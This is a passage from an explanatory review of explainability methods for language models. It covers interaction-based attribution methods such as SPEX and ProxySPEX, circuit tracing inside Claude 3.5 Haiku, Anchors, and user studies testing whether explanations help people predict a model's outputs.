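Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a photograph that a vision-language model had described as "A dog playing with a basketball". The patches showing the dog had positive interactions with those showing the ball, which they take as a sign that the model understands how the two relate. But a model that merely needed both objects to produce this sentence would have positive interactions too. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, so they were partly redundant.

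Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions slow to read and that the method can fail if the value function isn't sparse. A four-way interaction is harder to interpret than a highlighted word, and a single text can have dozens. Even a pairwise interaction can have the same value for opposite kinds of logic, as with the OR and AND models in Oh's example.

### Cheaper estimates

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that groups of features that interact strongly tend to contain smaller groups that do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact strongly, some pairs of these words usually do as well. In 20 texts and captioned images, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and dropped one feature at a time from each.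 More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

The method runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. These are sums of many small decision trees, and they learn this kind of nested structure well. The method then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough for the film reviews and captioned images.

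Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than a linear model with one weight per feature. When each method chose a fixed number of features to remove, removing ProxySPEX's choices also changed the output more. With the same limited number of runs, the original SPEX did worse than the linear model on most of the tasks. When only a few runs are possible, single-feature scores may therefore be more accurate than a poorly estimated list of interactions.

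The trees do less well when interactions are sparse but not nested. Exclusive or is an extreme case, because the pair has a large coefficient while each feature alone has a coefficient of zero. SPEX can find such a pair directly, but a tree must first split on one of the two features, even though that split alone brings no benefit.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX also has a more basic weakness, because it returns the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' interactions exactly and then estimates a correction from the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. They report lower errors than earlier methods on 54 datasets, including text, images and tables.

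The correction is hard to use on long texts. For interactions of order k among n features, Thies and colleagues' upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 words and interactions of order 3, a reliable correction would need far more than 10,000 runs. They mainly recommend it for fewer than 30 features, so for a typical prompt the user has only the interactions of the trees. A better estimate of an index also can't settle which index to use, and the indices disagree even on the exact function abcd.

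The models tested are also older than current ones. GPT-4o mini is the only commercial language model in the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments, and Kang and colleagues tested it on a single puzzle. Interactions in much larger models may be less sparse or less nested than in the small models tested.

### Predicting answers to edited questions

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested the accuracy of explanations by making realistic changes to the text instead of masking it. They asked whether an explanation of one answer could be used to predict what the model would do after such a change. The model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to answer questions about a passage.

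In one HotpotQA example, the question was whether two films were both documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the descriptions of both films, which suggests that the model compared them. But the answer stayed "yes" when Ye and colleagues replaced either or both of these words with "romance".

They prepared 50 such yes–no questions and recorded whether any edit changed the answer. For each explanation method, they computed scores from the original text alone, added up those involving the words they would later edit, and predicted a change if the total exceeded a threshold.

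Two other tests used added sentences. The first had 50 "bridge" questions, which require a person to find one fact in order to look up another. The added sentences answered only the main part of the question, to see whether the model ignored the rest. The second had 276 questions from SQuAD, another reading test, with added sentences designed to mislead. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions about whether the answers would change:

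| Method | Scores | Yes–no | Bridge | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | none | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| Model's confidence | none | 64 | 66 | 58 |
| LIME | tokens | 72 | 74 | 68 |
| SHAP | tokens | 72 | 76 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | tokens | 72 | 72 | 62 |
| DiffMask | tokens | 66 | 68 | 58 |
| Archipelago | pairs | 56 | 62 | 59 |
| Attention attribution | pairs | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | pairs | 84 | 78 | 70 |

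The last method, developed by Ye and colleagues, scores every pair of tokens by applying integrated gradients to the attention links between them, one layer at a time. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit this task better than token scores. The best pairwise method won all three comparisons, but it led by only one question out of 50 on the bridge questions. Archipelago, which also scores pairs, did worse than every token method on the first two tests. It keeps only a few tokens and masks the rest, which can make a passage nonsensical.

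Unlike the token methods, the winning method also used the network's attention links, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring pairs. The test added up all the pair scores involving the chosen words, so it mostly ignored which word was paired with which. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated for every method, because Ye and colleagues set each threshold to give the best result on the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

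Still, the study shows that even token scores contain some information about realistic edits, since LIME and SHAP did better than the model's confidence in all three tests. Rearranging the paragraphs often changed the answer, probably because the model had learned where answers tend to appear. None of the methods could account for this change.

Ye and colleagues mention in a footnote that a program approximating the model's behavior might be a more powerful explanation than any set of scores. At the time, nobody had a good way to build such a program for question answering.

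### Recall and two-step inference

A program can describe a model's intermediate steps, which interactions between inputs cannot. For example, a language model should complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One model might have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin", while another might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas.

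Suppose both models answer "Austin" if the prompt contains "Dallas" and "capital", and something else if either word is missing. If v is 1 for "Austin" and 0 for any other answer, both models have the value function of AND. They therefore have the same value for every subset of the words, whereas AND and OR share Shapley values but have different value functions. As a result, neither an index of any order nor minimal sufficient subsets can distinguish the two models.

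Some salience methods are designed to ignore how a model computes its output. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties that researchers use to compare attribution methods. It requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same scores, even if they compute it differently. This is sensible if scores are meant to describe the function, but it means they cannot be used to tell recall from inference.

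The difference can matter when a developer edits a model. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and the developer updated only each model's stored fact about the capital of Texas, the two-step model would output "Houston" for the question about Dallas, but the model that had memorised the answer would still output "Austin".

Testing more prompts can provide clues. If the model also gives the right answer for small towns, which texts rarely mention together with a state capital, it is more likely to be using two steps, though it could have memorised those answers too.

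### Tracing the steps inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Because single neurons in such a network usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million simpler units in place of most of the neurons. Many of these units respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers call the units "features", although the units belong to the network's internal activity, not its input.

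For each prompt, a program works backwards from the output and calculates how strongly each active unit contributed to later units. The result is a graph with units as nodes and their effects on one another as arrows. The researchers then remove the weak connections, group related units by hand and label each group.

In the Dallas graph, units for "Dallas" activate units for "Texas". The "Texas" units and units for "capital" then activate units that promote the answer "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use two-step inference and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

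Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of the original network:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" units weakened the "Texas" units but barely affected the units for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" units left the "Texas" units largely unchanged but weakened the units for naming a capital.
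- Suppressing the units for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the units for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

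Masking could not provide this evidence, because it works by changing the input, and here the input stayed the same. The swap shows that the model's answer can depend on an internal representation of the state, but not how much of the original answer came through that step and how much through the shortcut. Some similar swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the new place was not a US state.

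In a second case, the model planned possible rhymes before writing the line they would end. Asked for a rhyming couplet, it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" units there led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

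### How far the tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph contains error nodes that nobody can interpret. The labels and groups also depend on human judgment.

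The graphs take the attention patterns as given. They can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model's attention moved it there. For other tasks, how the attention patterns form may be the most important part of the computation.

Some interventions are stronger evidence than others. The procedure holds some of the network's activity fixed, so certain internal effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

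How parts combine also matters inside the network. Arrows from the "Texas" and "capital" groups to "Austin" do not by themselves show whether either group would be enough or both are necessary. To find out, researchers have to suppress the groups separately and together, just as removal methods do with words. ProxySPEX is one way to do this for many components at once. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of a Llama model, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer, as the features. They found that interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the model's accuracy in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

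When they used these results to choose which heads to switch off, the model stayed more accurate than when they used one score per head. They describe the search for important input combinations as a first step towards studying how a model computes with those inputs. In the Dallas example, the search would identify two words, and the researcher would then have to look for "Texas", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

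## Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

Tests with planted rules compare an explanation with the model but don't test what a reader learns from it. To test that, researchers ask people to predict the model's outputs. Someone who has learned a model's logic from explanations should predict its outputs for new or edited inputs better than someone who has seen only inputs and outputs. A model is called "simulatable" if people can predict its outputs for such inputs.

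The test has two versions. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input.

If people see the explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict, it may reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by solving the task themselves, without knowing anything about the model.

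### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, used forward simulation to compare LIME's scores with their own rule-based explanations. A rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z ) ≥ τ

where z is a random variation of x and τ is a threshold, which they set to 0.95. For the text "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". To check it, the program keeps these two words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables, the conditions can be ranges, such as a credit score of at most 649.

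An anchor is a sufficient subset in the sense that the prediction has to stay the same for at least 95% of the random variations that satisfy the rule. This test is stricter than occlusion but looser than a guarantee. The program estimates the percentage from samples, so the true figure has a small chance of being lower. Camburu and colleagues count Anchors among the methods that look for minimal sufficient subsets. Anchors doesn't strictly require minimality, but among the rules that pass, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs, which is usually short.

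In Ribeiro and colleagues' motivating example, LIME gave "not" a positive score in a sentence with "not bad", which might lead a reader to expect "not" to have the same effect in a sentence with "not good". The anchors keep each pair of words together.

Anchors are less useful for predictions near the decision boundary. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, occupation and marital status. Few other people would meet all nine, and Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be preferable in such cases.

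### Twenty-six students and an "I don't know" option

The study had 26 participants, all students with some training in machine learning. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. For each model, the students looked at ten predictions and then predicted the output for ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME for one model and anchors for the other. They were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

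| Model | Explanations seen | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Income | one LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% |
| Income | one anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% |
| Income | two LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% |
| Income | two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% |
| Re-arrest | none | 64% | 83% | 53% |
| Re-arrest | one LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% |
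| Re-arrest | two LIME | 63% | 73% | 46% |
| Re-arrest | two anchors | 45% | 96% | 43% |

Ribeiro and colleagues report the first two percentages, and the last column is approximately their product. They conclude that anchors let people predict more precisely and with less effort. After seeing one explanation of the income model, students took 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 29 with LIME. The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two images. When they answered, they were right 93% and 99% of the time with anchors, against 58% and 76% with LIME, but they again answered much less often with anchors.

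The last column, however, shows that students with LIME made more correct predictions in all four comparisons and for both images. If every "I don't know" about income or re-arrest is counted as a coin toss, each format does better in two of the four comparisons. Anchors therefore suit someone who would rather make no prediction than a wrong one, but the study doesn't show that they convey more about the model overall.

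### When people have to answer every time

Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) removed the "I don't know" option because it favours explanations that apply to only a few inputs. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions about neural networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews or predicted people's income from tabular data.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The model was right on half the cases in the tests, so guessing the true label didn't help.

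Besides LIME and Anchors, the study included two methods that rely on examples. "Prototype" is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored cases, and "decision boundary" shows step by step how an input could change until the prediction flips. A fifth condition combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Explanation | Text | Table | Forward | Counterfactual |
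|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the 20 effects, only those of LIME on tabular data and Prototype in the counterfactual test are distinguishable from zero. Even if no explanation helped, about one result in 20 would pass this threshold by chance. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods failed, or that LIME beat Anchors on tabular data.

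One of the edited reviews shows why a sufficient subset may not help with a counterfactual question. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the prediction became negative. The anchor no longer applied, and LIME didn't help either because it gave all the changed words tiny weights.

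Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that the prediction changed about half the time. This prevents people from doing well by always answering "no change", but it also puts anchors at a disadvantage. If every edit kept the anchor's words, a rule that holds for 95% of ordinary variations would be right for only about half of these edits.

### Weights and rules for the same model

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews several later comparisons of scores and rules, whose results also conflict. The paper's own study, with 340 people recruited online, suggests that which works better depends partly on the model.

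In one study, small neural networks classified wines and mushrooms from six attributes each. The meanings of the classes were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One group saw weights from a linear model that imitated the network, another saw a small decision tree that imitated it, and a third saw a random mix. Both imitations agreed with the network in 90% of the test cases. These explanations describe the whole model, so they are neither SHAP scores nor sufficient subsets, but the comparison is relevant because a tree can represent interactions that a list of weights can't.

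For the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly, against 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For the wines, people given the weights did better than those given the tree when they had to work from memory (72.3% against 63.9%) and when they had to change one attribute to flip the prediction (43.6% against 26.8%).

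This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which additive scores lose information unless the model is additive. However, Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, which may have made it easier to use. Two datasets are too few to separate these causes, and the study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either format helped.

### Correct heatmaps

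In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can work out a rule from highlights alone. They showed 200 people curves with a heatmap over them and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. The AI was simulated and followed a simple rule. It chose class A if one short stretch of the curve had a peak, and class B if that stretch had a valley. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys that didn't affect its choice.

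The heatmap marked the stretch of the curve that mattered but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 63% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% overlap and 53% at 55% overlap. The difference between fully correct heatmaps and those with 85% overlap was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps.

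The average of 69% combines two groups. Of the 51 people with correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to explain it, since abstract curves are hard to describe.

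This rule involved one feature and no interactions, and the heatmap was as correct as a heatmap can be. A rule that combines several features would presumably be harder to find. But the curves were deliberately meaningless, and people may be able to infer more from similar highlights in a subject they know.

### Feeling that one understands

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they can predict the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, although the combination had no clear effect on how accurately participants predicted the model. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a small relationship is still possible.

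*Features of Explainability* (2022) found a similar gap in a study of 127 volunteers and a simple AI system. Explanations of what would have changed a decision were no better than causal explanations at helping people predict the system's decisions, but people found them more satisfying and trusted them more.

In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of the people with correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those with the least accurate heatmaps, whose predictions were barely better than chance. Across the four groups, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was at most 0.24, but for people with fully correct heatmaps it was between 0.28 and 0.43.

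These studies used different explanations and tasks, so the gap between perceived and measured understanding is better established than the advantage of any one format. The gap doesn't always appear, though. In the Anchors study, 24 of the 26 students expected to be more precise with anchors, and their results mostly matched that expectation.

### What a successful prediction shows

If people predict a model's outputs better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contained information they could use, but it may still be incorrect. It could have helped by revealing the output or by drawing attention to something that merely tends to occur with it. A failure to predict doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either, since many people failed with Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, which were correct. In the Dallas example, predicting the outputs also can't show whether the model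 recalled the answer or inferred it in two steps.

The result also depends on the test inputs and the model. Anchors do better when new inputs satisfy their conditions, but they are useless when edits remove those conditions. Weights do better when the model is nearly linear. A fair comparison would include models with and without strong interactions, and report results separately for inputs that an anchor covers and inputs that it doesn't.

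Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which makes larger tests affordable. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator can predict the output without the explanation, its success is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### The comparison that is still missing

Camburu and colleagues left to future work whether people benefit from Shapley values, minimal sufficient subsets or both together, and no published study appears to have tested this. The closest test is Hase and Bansal's combined condition, which had no clear effect. It included LIME's scores and anchors, but also two other kinds of explanation.

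There also appears to be no study that compares how well people predict a model from the same scores with and without interaction values. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for more user studies because interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand. Later work has mostly produced new explanation formats. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, score groups of interacting features and argue that the result is easier to interpret than a list of every interaction. The requirements for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays interactions among several features, came from earlier research and discussions with three machine-learning experts.

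The lender from the earlier sections would make a simple test. Participants would see the explanation for an applicant with a steady income and a clean credit record, then predict the rating of an applicant with only one of the two. With a baseline of 0, participants who saw only the Shapley values would have to guess whether the lender requires both or accepts either. Participants who saw a complete list of minimal sufficient subsets could work out the rule, but only an experiment can show how many would do so.
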